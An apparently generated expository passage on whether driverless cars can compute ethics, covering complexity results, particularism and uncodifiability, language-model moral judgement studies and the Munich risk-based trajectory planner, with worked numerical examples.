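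Many problems have no known polynomial method, and there is good reason to think that none exists. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial method for it would also give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial method exists for some of those quick-to-check problems, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP. *PSPACE-complete* problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and they are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

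The table assumes that the car has to score every complete plan separately, which is true if a plan's value can depend in any way on the whole sequence of manoeuvres. But the cost functions described earlier are simpler. They add up a cost for each moment that depends only on the state of the road and what the car does then, so a planner can work backwards. For each possible state of the road, it finds the manoeuvre with the lowest cost at the last step. It then uses those results to find the manoeuvre with the lowest total cost at the step before, and repeats this back to the first step. If the program distinguishes 10,000 states and each manoeuvre has a predictable result, planning 20 steps takes 10,000 × 5 × 20 = 1 million calculations instead of 95 trillion.

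This shortcut makes the moral assumption that the cost of a manoeuvre doesn't depend on who has already borne a risk. If we think it unfair for the car to impose an extra risk on the same person twice, the program has to keep a record of who has borne one. With ten people nearby there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible records, and the number of calculations rises from a million to about a billion. When fairness depends on history, it is harder to compute than a simple total, and engineers may be tempted to leave it out for that reason.

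### What different ethical theories cost to compute

*Consequentialism*, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results, poses a computational problem because an agent has to predict those results. One common tool for prediction is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Calculating a probability exactly in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating it to within a guaranteed margin. However, the calculation is easy if the causes form a single chain.

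The partially observable Markov decision process, the model on which Roff based her case, is even harder to solve. Finding the best policy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, and with no limit the problem is undecidable. Undecidability therefore does arise in a model that engineers use for driving, but the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, greatly reduces its importance. If γ is 0.9, everything after the fiftieth step can make up at most about 0.5% of the largest possible total reward, because 0.9^50 is about 0.005. A planner that ignores those later steps will lose very little, though even the shortened problem may be intractable.

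*Deontology*, which judges actions by rules and duties, may take less computation than consequentialism, because a program can check a rule such as "never drive through a red light" against each action in a plan, one at a time. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), report that earlier analyses disagree. Reynolds found that both approaches need exponential time in the worst case. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel found that the time needed to check a plan against duties grows in proportion to the plan's length, while the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete.

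How hard it is to compute the right action depends on the rule. Even a rule such as "never endanger anyone" requires a car to predict the results of its actions, just as a consequentialist does. A rule such as "drive as you would want everyone to drive" also brings in other people's choices. A pattern of behaviour is stable if nobody gains by abandoning it, and finding the stable pattern with the highest total benefit is NP-hard even for two people. A shared signal such as a traffic light makes it easier to find a stable pattern, but finding the best one is often still NP-hard with many drivers.

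*Virtue ethics* puts good character, formed by experience, ahead of rules and results. Designers of moral machines often treat it as a problem of learning from examples of good conduct. This leaves out a good deal of the theory, but it allows one to estimate how many examples a machine would need. A standard result in learning theory is that a sufficient number is

n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here ε is the error rate we will tolerate, δ is the chance we will accept that the error rate exceeds ε, and |H| is the number of rules the machine can choose from. The formula assumes that one of those rules fits all the training examples and that the machine will face cases of the same kind.

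Suppose a car is learning when to give way, and describes each scene by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark and whether a child is near. We want it to be right in 99% of scenes, with 99% confidence. If it considers only simple rules, in which each feature must be present, must be absent or does not matter, there are 3^20 possible rules, and about 2,700 examples are enough. If it considers every possible way of sorting the scenes, the same calculation gives about 73 million examples. That is about 70 times the number of scenes that 20 features can describe, so the car would hardly be generalising. Learning is practical only if somebody first narrows down the possible rules, and that person may exclude the right one.

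Assuming P ≠ NP, these results show that a perfect moral machine is impossible, if "perfect" means finding the best action in every situation within a practical time. They don't show how well an imperfect machine could do.

### Settling for less than the best

The results above mostly concern the worst case. An algorithm that is impractically slow on some inputs may be quick on nearly all the inputs it receives in practice. Englert and colleagues similarly note that the cases in which a machine must fail under their theorem might be rare and artificial, though they add that it is surprisingly hard to define a "typical" program when there are infinitely many.

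A small experiment by Stenseke and Balkenius shows how much the method of choosing an action can matter. They built a simulated world of ten situations, gave the outcomes of the possible actions random values between −40 and +40, and ran three programs for 300 decisions each. The first program tried every action and then searched the results for the best. The second took any action it had found to have a positive value, which was much faster but often missed the best. The third explored like the first, but stored each best action as a rule for that situation. It reached the same optimum as the first with a twentieth of the computation.

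The experiment differs greatly from real driving. Its ten situations repeated in exactly the same form, and the programs learned what an action was worth by trying it, which a car cannot do with a child in front of it. However, engineers can move the learning into simulation, and Stenseke and Balkenius suggest that a car with good sensors and enough training might need only a trivial amount of computation when it meets a dilemma, since most of the work would have been done beforehand.

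Accepting an action that is good enough also requires a standard. A planner might stop searching once it finds a path with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone, but an engineer has to choose that figure. A stricter threshold would mean more searching, and perhaps more braking when the search ran out of time.

In January 2026 Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality*, offered a way to describe such compromises. They distinguish *moral breadth*, roughly how many parties and relations between them an agent takes into account, from *moral depth*, how far it follows the consequences. In their simplest model, the cost of thinking is

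αb + βbH^p

where b is the number of parties plus the number of direct influences between them, H is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and α, β and p are constants. With a fixed budget, more breadth means less depth.

Suppose all three constants are 1 and a car has a budget of 1,000 units. With ten road users and every pair connected, b is 10 + 45 = 55, and the car can look 17 steps ahead. With 20 road users, b is 20 + 190 = 210, and it can look only 3 steps ahead. The car could look further ahead by ignoring the influence that road users who are far apart have on each other, which would be sensible on most roads. Kanwal and colleagues likewise note that the number of plans to compare may grow exponentially in the worst case but can remain polynomial when interactions are local.

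An approximation can still produce the wrong choice, as they show with an invented example about moderating an online community. The moderator can sanction only two extremists, or also sanction a third member who connects them to the moderates. When the program looks two steps ahead, the harsher policy seems better, scoring −0.088 against −0.297 for the milder one. When it looks ten steps ahead, resentment has had time to build up, and the harsher policy scores −0.715 against −0.581. The milder policy remains better in the long run. Too little breadth causes the same mistake, because a program that groups the connecting member with the extremists cannot sanction them and leave him alone.

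A driving program could go wrong in both ways. A car that plans only two seconds ahead might swerve to avoid a cyclist and then be unable to avoid a pedestrian. And a program that puts cyclists and motorcyclists in a single class cannot give them different amounts of room, even if everybody at the company thinks it should.

### Human limits

Kanwal and colleagues apply their model of this trade-off to any finite agent, human or machine, and suggest that the familiar ethical theories are partly ways of saving effort. In their account, utilitarianism considers many people but simplifies their interests, duties reduce the options to examine, and a virtuous person relies on habits acquired earlier. They admit that these are caricatures. The account also needs a fixed moral objective against which to measure each shortcut, and a follower of Kant would deny that respect for persons is a quick way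 of estimating total welfare.

Still, the comparison weakens any argument that intractability disqualifies machines in particular. Human drivers do not compare 95 trillion plans either, and if their judgement is computation, the same limits apply to it. They might recognise the right action in some way that is not computation, but that claim would need evidence that these theorems do not provide.

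Stenseke and Balkenius proposed *moral tractability* as a field of research into the computing resources that moral decisions require. The *moral tractability thesis* goes further in holding that moral thinking has to stay within what an agent can compute with its resources, so a theory meant to guide action should not require more. This resembles the old principle that "ought" implies "can", and it affects blame. A driver who had half a second to react may reasonably plead that there was no time to think, but that plea is less convincing from a manufacturer, which had years to think and also chose the car's processor.

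### What the theorems mean for driving

A car in traffic plans a few seconds ahead and usually chooses from a finite list of paths. If its cost function is computable, finding the path with the lowest score is decidable, because the program can score each path and keep the best. Predicting what another car's software will do also becomes decidable over a limited number of steps. For example, one can find out whether a known program will order a swerve within its next ten million steps on a given input by running it for that many steps.

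So undecidability does very little to support the third step of the argument in the case of driving. It limits what a general-purpose inspector of software could guarantee, which is a reason for manufacturers to write programs that others can verify. Intractability supports the step rather more. A program cannot compare all long plans or follow every consequence for everyone nearby, so engineers have to decide how far it looks ahead, whom it treats as a separate individual and what it does when time runs out. These decisions can change who gets hurt, even though they look like technical settings.

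Neither kind of result addresses Roff's more basic objection, because all the results about finding the best action assume that a way to score actions already exists. In the earlier example of the truck and the cyclist, two lane positions led to the same number of deaths but different victims, and no amount of computing power would settle which to choose.

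## Whether moral judgement can be written as rules or learned from examples

Before a program can look for the best action, someone has to specify what makes one action better than another. Several philosophers doubt that anyone could do this completely, because they hold that ethics is *uncodifiable*, meaning that no set of rules could replace judgement. They think that a hard case can have a right answer and that a sensible person may see it, but that nobody could write down in advance how she does so.

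### The kind person's knowledge

The best-known argument is that of John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A kind person reliably sees what kindness requires of her and acts on it. Since she reliably gets it right, her kindness is a sort of knowledge.
2. She can't do this by attending to people's feelings alone. Sometimes sparing one person's feelings would violate another's rights, and she has to see that too. So she must be sensitive to everything that can matter morally.
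3. If rules could express this knowledge, one could derive each of her judgements by applying a general rule to the facts of the case.
4. But however carefully somebody drew up the rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong, even to an author who had not changed her mind.
5. So no set of rules fully expresses what she knows.

The argument depends mainly on step 4, for which McDowell offers little direct evidence. He thinks it should be obvious to "an unprejudiced eye", and cites Aristotle's view that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. Moral codes have often needed new exceptions, so the step is plausible, but nobody has proved it as mathematicians have proved the halting theorem.

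McDowell puts more effort into removing a reason to resist the conclusion, which is that people tend to assume anyone who judges consistently must be following a rule. He answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, sure that he is carrying on as before. His earlier correct answers could not establish how he had understood the instruction. In McDowell's view, we expect other people to write 1002 because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If even arithmetic rests on that shared sense, we cannot object to moral judgement for resting on it too. A teacher shows a child a few examples of kindness and talks a little about them, and the child goes on to new cases without ever having heard a complete rule.

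However, a pocket calculator will display 1002 whatever our confidence in each other is based on. If Wittgenstein's example ruled out moral machines, it would also rule out adding machines. The example is about what human understanding consists in, and it leaves open whether a machine could reach the same answers by other means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) adds that such arguments seem to apply wherever people use concepts, so they may not show anything special about morality.

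### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell, and denies that moral thought needs principles at all. This position is called *particularism*, and its opponents are *generalists*. *Moral Particularism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the case for it:

1. A fact can be a reason for something in one case and a reason against it in another. If a thing looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy calls this the *holism of reasons*.
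2. Moral reasons work in the same way as other reasons. Breaking the law usually counts against an action, but may count in its favour as a protest against a law that intrudes on private life.
3. A moral principle gives some feature a fixed role. Either the feature always settles whether an action is right, or it always counts on the same side.
4. If features need not have fixed roles, moral thought can't depend on a supply of such principles.

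If somebody promises not to keep her next three promises, it is hard to believe that each of those three still gives her a reason to keep it. A generalist can amend the principle that promises give reasons, so that a promise counts unless it was a promise to do something immoral, or unless someone extracted it by threats, and so on. Dancy objects that the amended principle no longer states a reason, because the promise is the reason and the additions are only conditions under which it is one. This is a fair objection for a philosopher who wants to know why an action is right, but a programmer may not mind as long as the list of conditions is finite.

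Dancy's holism creates a difficulty for the simplest cost functions, in which each term always counts for an action or always counts against it. Suppose an engineer adds a term that rewards leaving a cyclist more room. The extra room usually makes the cyclist safer, but near a junction another driver may try to squeeze into the gap, and the term then rewards the wrong action.

The engineer can handle this by making the reward depend on whether a junction is near. Generalists make the same point in reply to Dancy. For example, a staircase light may have one switch upstairs and one downstairs. Neither position of the upstairs switch always turns the light on, because the effect depends on the position of the downstairs switch. Yet a list of four lines, one for each combination of positions, fully describes when the light is on. Reasons could likewise depend on context and still follow a pattern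 that one can write down.

To rule this out, particularists need the stronger claim that no finite formula can take all the reasons present in a case and return the verdict. According to the encyclopedia's entry on the debate, Selim Berker argues that this claim would undermine their own view. If the way reasons combine cannot be stated, he argues, it is hard to explain what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of anything.

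Driving may also be more regular than the rest of life. The generalist can concede that leaving extra room sometimes helps and sometimes harms, but still insist that lowering somebody's risk of death always counts in favour of a manoeuvre. Dancy doubts that even virtues always count in favour of an action. He suggests that wiping a torturer's brow might be considerate but that this is no reason to do it, though few cases like this arise in traffic.

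### From moral judgement to machines

In 2015 the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser turned uncodifiability into an argument about machines. They were writing about autonomous weapons:

1. Programmers build a robot out of explicit instructions, so a robot could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could codify moral judgement.
2. Nobody can codify it.
3. So a robot cannot exercise moral judgement.

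They leave open whether moral judgement instead requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions until they fit together, but they doubt that a computer could have any of these. They concede that a machine might make fewer mistakes of fact, such as failing to notice someone, and fewer practical mistakes, such as reacting too late. They expect driverless cars to have these advantages and accept that such advantages could outweigh their objection.

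To see how much this concession matters, suppose that in a million awkward situations human drivers react too late 200 times and misjudge whose safety should come first 5 times. In the same situations, driverless cars react too late 20 times and misjudge priorities 50 times. The cars make ten times as many moral misjudgements, but 70 mistakes in total against the humans' 205. If the mistakes are equally serious, a pedestrian has good reason to prefer the cars.

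The argument's conclusion is also about *exercising* judgement, but a cyclist needs the car to do what a person of good judgement would do, and how the car arrives at it matters little to her. So the more useful question is whether a program can still produce the right behaviour if moral judgement cannot be written as rules.

### The cat and the truck

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagines a programmer who tells a car to stop whenever there is a cat in the road (TrustedReviews, *Getting driverless cars to make ethical decisions is ‘impossible’, says Oxford professor*). But if a big truck is close behind at 70 mph and the driver's children are in the car, the car should kill the cat, so the rule needs an exception. Floridi says one could go on adding "only if" and "unless" without end.

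The case is useful because hardly anyone disputes the answer. If programming is impossible here, the reason can't be that people lack an agreed standard.

A program written as a list of rules would keep growing, but a cost function handles this case without any "unless". Suppose the penalty is 100 points for killing the cat and 100,000 for a crash that kills someone in the car. If the car carries on, it has a 90% chance of hitting the cat, so the expected penalty is 90. If it brakes with nothing behind it, the expected penalty is close to zero, so it brakes. If a truck is well behind, braking might carry a 0.01% chance of a fatal crash. The expected penalty is then 10, and the car still brakes. If the truck is right behind, the chance might be 5%, which raises the expected penalty to 5,000, and the car carries on. The decision changes when the chance of a fatal crash from braking passes 0.09%.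 Ice on the road, a heavier truck or a broken brake light affects the decision by changing that probability, so nobody has to list them as exceptions.

So an endless list of conditions need not require an endless program, since a short rule like "add 2" covers infinitely many cases. But the formula deals only with conditions that change how likely or how bad the listed outcomes are. Other conditions raise the question of what belongs in the formula. The truck's driver may be following illegally closely, and perhaps his own safety should then count for less. Floridi mentions that the children are the driver's own. A parent may put her children first, but it is not obvious that a manufacturer may do so on her behalf when the person at risk is somebody else's child. Each of these conditions needs a new term in the formula and a moral decision about how much weight to give it.

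Floridi argues more broadly that roads are an "open world". He compares driving with a game of chess in which one player pulls out a gun and forbids a move, which no chess program could deal with. On the road, a woman waving her arms may want a lift, or may be warning drivers that the bridge ahead has collapsed. If the program has no way to represent a warning, the cost function gives it no weight. This is a serious practical problem, though Waymo's record seems to weaken Floridi's doubt that a car could succeed in such an environment without a human ready to take the wheel.

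Generalists have proposed principles that allow for the unexpected. Richard Holton suggests that "lying is wrong" means that if an action is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong, where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one in the circumstances. Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong in normal conditions, which need not include a game in which bluffing is part of the fun. Such principles may well be enough for a person. According to the encyclopedia's entry, a principle can usefully guide people even if they need judgement to apply it. But a program would still have to do the hardest part, which is to determine whether another principle overrides this one or whether conditions are normal. Generalists could therefore win the philosophical dispute without giving engineers anything they could program.

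Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend a view closer to what engineers need. They argue that a wise person could cope reliably with new situations only if moral reasons followed a regular pattern, with a finite number of considerations and a finite number of conditions that affect them. Nobody has written out this pattern, if it exists, and Mark Schroeder replies that their argument assumes too much about how far anyone's wisdom extends.

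### Rule 8 of the German Ethics Commission

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving raised a similar doubt about dilemma cases in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). According to its Rule 8, nobody can program a decision between one human life and another in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".

One of the Commission's reasons is that the right decision depends on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it. It also notes that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully, but may not be culpable. A court decides this afterwards, taking the special circumstances into account. The Commission thinks that one cannot readily turn such judgements into general rules beforehand, and so cannot program them either.

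The legal point would hold even if ethics were simple enough to write down. Suppose a driver with half a second to react swerves away from five people and kills a man on the pavement. The court may excuse him because he panicked, without approving of what he did. An engineer who took the rule "swerve towards the one" from that verdict would be making a policy of something the court had only excused.

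Still, people learn general rules from particular cases. Courts build precedents, and Rule 8 itself recommends that an independent public agency collect the lessons of accidents. "Unquestionable" is also a very high standard, and human decisions in such cases do not meet it either. The rule is compatible with some programs being much better than others.

The Commission also says, at the start of its report, that present technology cannot prevent every accident, which makes it "essential that decisions be taken when programming the software". This does not contradict Rule 8. Somebody must decide in advance, and any decision will be open to objection, as when legislators set a speed limit.

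The Commission accepted this consequence in its own work. Another of its rules requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people, which settles the case of the cat. The Commission admits that the rule could go badly wrong if the damaged property were a road tanker that spilled its oil, or the power grid of a large city. It adopted the rule anyway because it is technically feasible and should reduce harm in most cases. McDowell would predict such exceptions, but they do not justify leaving the car without a rule.

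### Objections that a complete rulebook would not answer

The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke to the Commission about dilemma cases, and Nathalie Weidenfeld made a separate objection in 2022, to optimisation itself. A program that optimises puts values on a single scale and trades them off, but in their view one person's right to life is not comparable with economic advantages or with other people's lives. They argue that a democratic constitution secures each individual's rights, and that benefits to others can't make up for violating them. A program that maximised the sum of life and health would therefore conflict with the constitutional order, even if its calculations were accurate.

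In one of their examples, six people walk into the road without looking, and the car can avoid them only by seriously injuring its occupant or a pedestrian on the pavement. A program that minimised injuries would spare the six careless people and seriously injure someone who had done nothing wrong.

This argument is about which procedure a car should run, and it does not show that the right procedure is incomputable. "Never steer onto an occupied pavement" is easier to compute than a sum of expected injuries, and a program can apply that rule first and then choose the remaining path with the fewest expected injuries. Risk is harder to handle because almost every path past a pedestrian has some tiny chance of killing her. A car that refused to impose any risk could not move, so somebody again has to choose a threshold. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld have a good case against sacrificing identified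 people for a better total, but it is much less clear how their principle would apply to the ordinary distribution of small risks, which even a speed limit involves.

Robert Sparrow makes a different objection in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021). He imagines that Adam must decide whether doctors should go to great lengths to keep his father alive. If they do, his father would probably survive for ten years with a reduced quality of life. If he dies, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well. Sparrow expects us to find this shallow, though nobody would think the same of a man who used an app to work out his mortgage payments or took a mechanic's advice about his engine.

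Sparrow, who draws on the work of Raimond Gaita, explains the difference in this way:

1. A moral problem belongs to the particular person who faces it. Adam can take advice, but if the choice was wrong, the remorse will be his.
2. The weight of moral advice depends partly on who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has lived through a similar choice and banal on a tea towel.
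3. A machine has no life that could give its words such weight, and we can't make sense of its feeling remorse.
4. So a machine can neither have moral authority nor face a moral decision of its own.

The argument applies equally to programmed rules and to learned behaviour, so better training would not answer it. But Sparrow accepts that engineers can design machines that do better or worse by goals people have set. He concludes that human beings, whether designers or users, do all the ethics involved in using AI and bear the responsibility for it. This supports the fourth step of the argument about driverless cars, that whoever writes the program settles a moral question, but it has less bearing on whether the car can behave well. Adam's example is also unusually intimate, since most people obey speed limits without knowing or caring how the legislators have lived.

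Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, accept much of this scepticism but still want to build better cars. They hold that a machine does not understand the symbols it processes, and that a value such as dignity "is not computable". They ask us to imagine a coffee machine that decides whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no opinion about women, but its behaviour is discriminatory and its designers ought to change it. Similarly, engineers can constrain a car to do as little harm as possible without supposing that it deliberates.

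### Learning without a rulebook

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser assume that programmers would have to write moral judgement as explicit instructions. A network that learns from examples contains no list of moral principles, so it does not need a code of ethics that nobody can write.

Even if moral judgement cannot be codified, a computer could still give the right answers. Over a few seconds, a car's sensors can deliver only a finite number of different readings, and its controls allow only a finite number of responses. So whatever the right moral standard is, provided it ranks the responses, some table pairs every possible reading with the best response available on that evidence. A program could look up its answers in that table even if no principle connected them, though particularists and generalists agree that the table would not count as a set of moral principles, since it would explain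 nothing.

But nobody knows what is in the table, and it would be far too long to write out. Even twenty yes-or-no features would give more than a million rows. Training a network amounts to estimating the whole table from a small sample of its rows.

*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) compares this with Aristotle's account of virtue, in which people become good through experience. In McDowell's account, pupils also learn from a few examples and apply what they learned to new ones. But he explains their success by the human nature and way of life they share with their teachers, which a network does not have. A language model does train on an enormous written record of that way of life, but one has to test whether this is an adequate substitute.

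For cars, the most obvious source of examples is human driving. Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, object that a car would learn common behaviour from it, which may not be ethical. Many drivers speed and follow too closely. Serious cases are also rare. Etzioni and Etzioni cite an American figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At 12,000 miles a year for 50 years, that is about one death per 150 driving lifetimes, and few of those deaths would involve a choice between victims. Simulation can supply more such cases, but, as Roff pointed out, someone then has to specify the right response to each.

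### Delphi and later language models

In 2021, researchers released Delphi, a language model they had trained on a large collection of crowd-sourced moral judgements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it was more robust to small changes of context than some earlier models, and that many people found its answers to dilemmas intuitive. Critics objected that the data came from a narrow range of people, and that Delphi was presented as a future source of moral judgement when it represented only what those people thought. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that some also argued that an average of moral judgements "is not inherently correct", and that morality is too complex and open-ended for a machine to learn.

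General-purpose language models have since overtaken Delphi, and their results make it hard to maintain that machines cannot learn moral verdicts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, in which people rated a model's moral justifications and advice as comparable to or better than those of professional ethicists. It also cites evidence that researchers can identify moral categories in a model's internal activity, although nobody had specifically trained the model to represent them. McDowell's step 4 may be true, but networks have still learned a good deal of what he thought no code could contain.

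However, the agreement is less secure than it looks. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that induced positive emotions made them more willing to accept an action, while negative ones made them less willing. These shifts reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts. Human annotators showed no such systematic shift. More capable models were less susceptible, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

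*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a problem that matters more for cars. In a study by Takemoto, larger models closely matched the overall preferences of people who had judged dilemmas involving driverless cars, but the models' choices exaggerated those preferences and were almost deterministic. If 60% of people would protect the pedestrian in a given dilemma and 40% the occupant, a model that always protects the pedestrian agrees with the majority, but a fleet running that model would never act on the minority's preference.

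A model's statements are also an uncertain guide to its decisions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about healthcare, cites recent research in which models' stated moral positions differed from their later choices. A driverless car might therefore fail to give cyclists more room even if its model could explain why they need it.

### Whether matching human verdicts is enough

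Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested whether people and models who agree on a verdict also agree on the reasons. He collected verdicts and reasons from human annotators and several models on 500 items in five areas of moral judgement. The models often agreed with the human majority's verdict, but even then they gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect, promises, justice and what people deserve.

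A car's reasons matter even to a pedestrian who only wants it to stop, because verdicts that rest on different reasons can match in familiar cases and differ in new ones. The pupil's answers, for example, matched his teacher's only as far as 1000. Suppose two programs both give way to children on pedestrian crossings, one because children are vulnerable and the other because people on crossings have priority. They behave identically in every test at a crossing, but when a child runs out between parked cars, only the first gives her special protection.

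More testing helps, within limits. If a program agrees with human judges in all of 3,000 test cases, statisticians can be 95% confident that it would disagree with them in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases of the same kind. The test guarantees nothing about other kinds of cases. In the invented fleet that passes between a truck and a cyclist 50 million times a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still allow up to 50,000 disagreements annually.

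Even if a program matched human verdicts perfectly, in new cases as well as old ones, whether it was computing ethics would depend on what makes a moral verdict right. If the right answer is whatever people would judge after careful thought, the program computes it. If people can be wrong, as Sparrow points out majorities were about slavery, the program copies their mistakes along with their insights, and we can't tell which are which from its agreement with them. Where people disagree, as they do about the tunnel, no program can match them all, so an engineer who trains it has to choose whose verdicts to use.

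Uncodifiability therefore supports the third step of the argument less than its defenders hoped. It gives engineers good reason to distrust any short list of rules, but a computable procedure might still give the right answer in most conflicts, or even in all of them. Engineers would have no way to recognise such a procedure, because they could check its answers in the disputed cases only if they already knew which answers were right.

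## Ethical theories turned into driving software

Some engineers and philosophers have not waited for agreement on the disputed cases. They translate a clearly stated ethical principle into a formula and have a driving program apply it. The planners they have designed are a direct test of the argument's third step, because each is a computable procedure that gives an answer when people's interests conflict. It is hard to say, however, what would make that answer right.

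### The Munich planner

The most fully developed example comes from the Technical University of Munich. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) describes a planner that aims to distribute risk fairly among everyone on the road. The planner generates many candidate paths, estimates the risk each poses to each road user, sets aside those that are too dangerous, and chooses the best-scoring path from the rest.

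The planner calculates risk as the probability of a collision times the harm it would cause, R = p × H. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a spread of less likely positions around it. The planner uses these predictions to calculate p at each moment.

Harm runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible injury. It depends mainly on how much the collision changes a person's speed. When road users A and B collide, the change for A is

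Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions, so the square root is simply the speed at which the two come together. Suppose a 1,600 kg car travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist riding at 20 km/h, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. They come together at 30 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2. The planner converts this change into harm with an S-shaped curve,

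H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

where c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and gender, and they declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

A path lasts several seconds, so the planner takes the highest value of p × H along it as a person's risk. It also has a *maximum acceptable risk*. If some paths stay below this limit, the planner chooses among them by adding up scores for risk, comfort and progress. If none does, it compares paths by risk alone. TUM's press release *Autonomous driving* (2023) gives the example of a car that is about to overtake a bicycle while a truck is approaching in the other lane. If the situation is unclear, the car stays behind the bicycle until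 the risk to everyone is acceptable.

The ethical principles are in the cost for risk. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral thesis, gives it as

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

where n is the number of road users, each w is a weight, and the terms are as follows:

- J_B is the average risk. Minimising it also minimises the total, as a utilitarian would want.
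- J_E is the average difference between two road users' risks, and stands for equality.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however improbable, raised to a power that brings it into line with the other terms. It gives priority to whoever would be worst off.
- J_R is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by r, that person's responsibility for the danger, which is at least 0 and always less than 1.

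The last term in effect discounts the first. If a pedestrian who runs into the road has an r of 0.3, the average counts only 70% of his risk. Motor vehicles always get a small r because their weight and speed endanger others. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that responsibility can be more complicated, since a pedestrian may run into the road out of carelessness or because someone is chasing him.

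### Three paths past a cyclist

The scene with the truck and the cyclist shows how far these principles can diverge. Suppose the car has three possible paths, which differ in speed and position. The risks below are invented figures for the chance of serious harm per million passes.

| Path | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Difference | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
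| B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Path A has the lowest total, B is the most equal, and C is best for whoever is worse off. A program can combine the three principles by multiplying each of the last three columns by a weight, adding the results, and choosing the path with the lowest score.

| Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
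| All equal to 1 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | C |
| 10 on the total, 1 on the others | 25.8 | 29.4 | 26.4 | A |
| 10 on the difference, 1 on the others | 22.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | B |

The program calculates correctly every time. If the other weights stay at 1, its choice switches from C to A when the weight on the total passes 8, and from C to B when the weight on the difference passes 4.

The last row is open to what philosophers call the *levelling-down objection*. Path B is more dangerous than C for both the cyclist and the occupant, so a car that chooses B makes both worse off for the sake of equality. This seems a sufficient reason to reject any weights that lead to B.

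There is no such argument for choosing between A and C. Over the imagined fleet's 50 million passes a year, path A would seriously harm 10 occupants and 100 cyclists, and path C would seriously harm 60 occupants and 65 cyclists. Path A harms 15 fewer people, but nearly all its victims are cyclists. Someone who cares most about the number of victims will prefer A, while someone who thinks cyclists should not bear most of the danger from cars will prefer C.

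The Munich formula is itself open to the levelling-down objection with some weights. Suppose two people have risks of 2 and 1 in a thousand. The average is 1.5 and the difference is 1, for a total of 2.5. If the second person's risk rises to 2, the average becomes 2 and the difference 0, so the total falls to 2. With equal weights, the score therefore improves when one person is put in more danger and nobody gains, as long as the worst possible harm stays the same. This can happen whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations. The survey-based weights in Geisslinger's thesis avoid the problem because they put 53.5% on average risk and only 11.7% on equality.

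Geisslinger defends the mixture by showing how each principle can go wrong on its own. A car that considered only equality would choose certain harm of the greatest possible severity to two people over a 10% chance of a slight injury to one of them. A car that minimized only average risk would expose one person to a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm rather than expose two people to a 50% chance each of a harm of 0.6.

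The worst-harm term has a different weakness in that it ignores probability. Moving 20 centimetres away from a cyclist makes a collision less likely but hardly changes how badly it would hurt her. The term therefore favours slowing down but hardly favours leaving more room. The example above used the higher *risk* instead, which depends on the car's position.

### Two thousand simulated scenes

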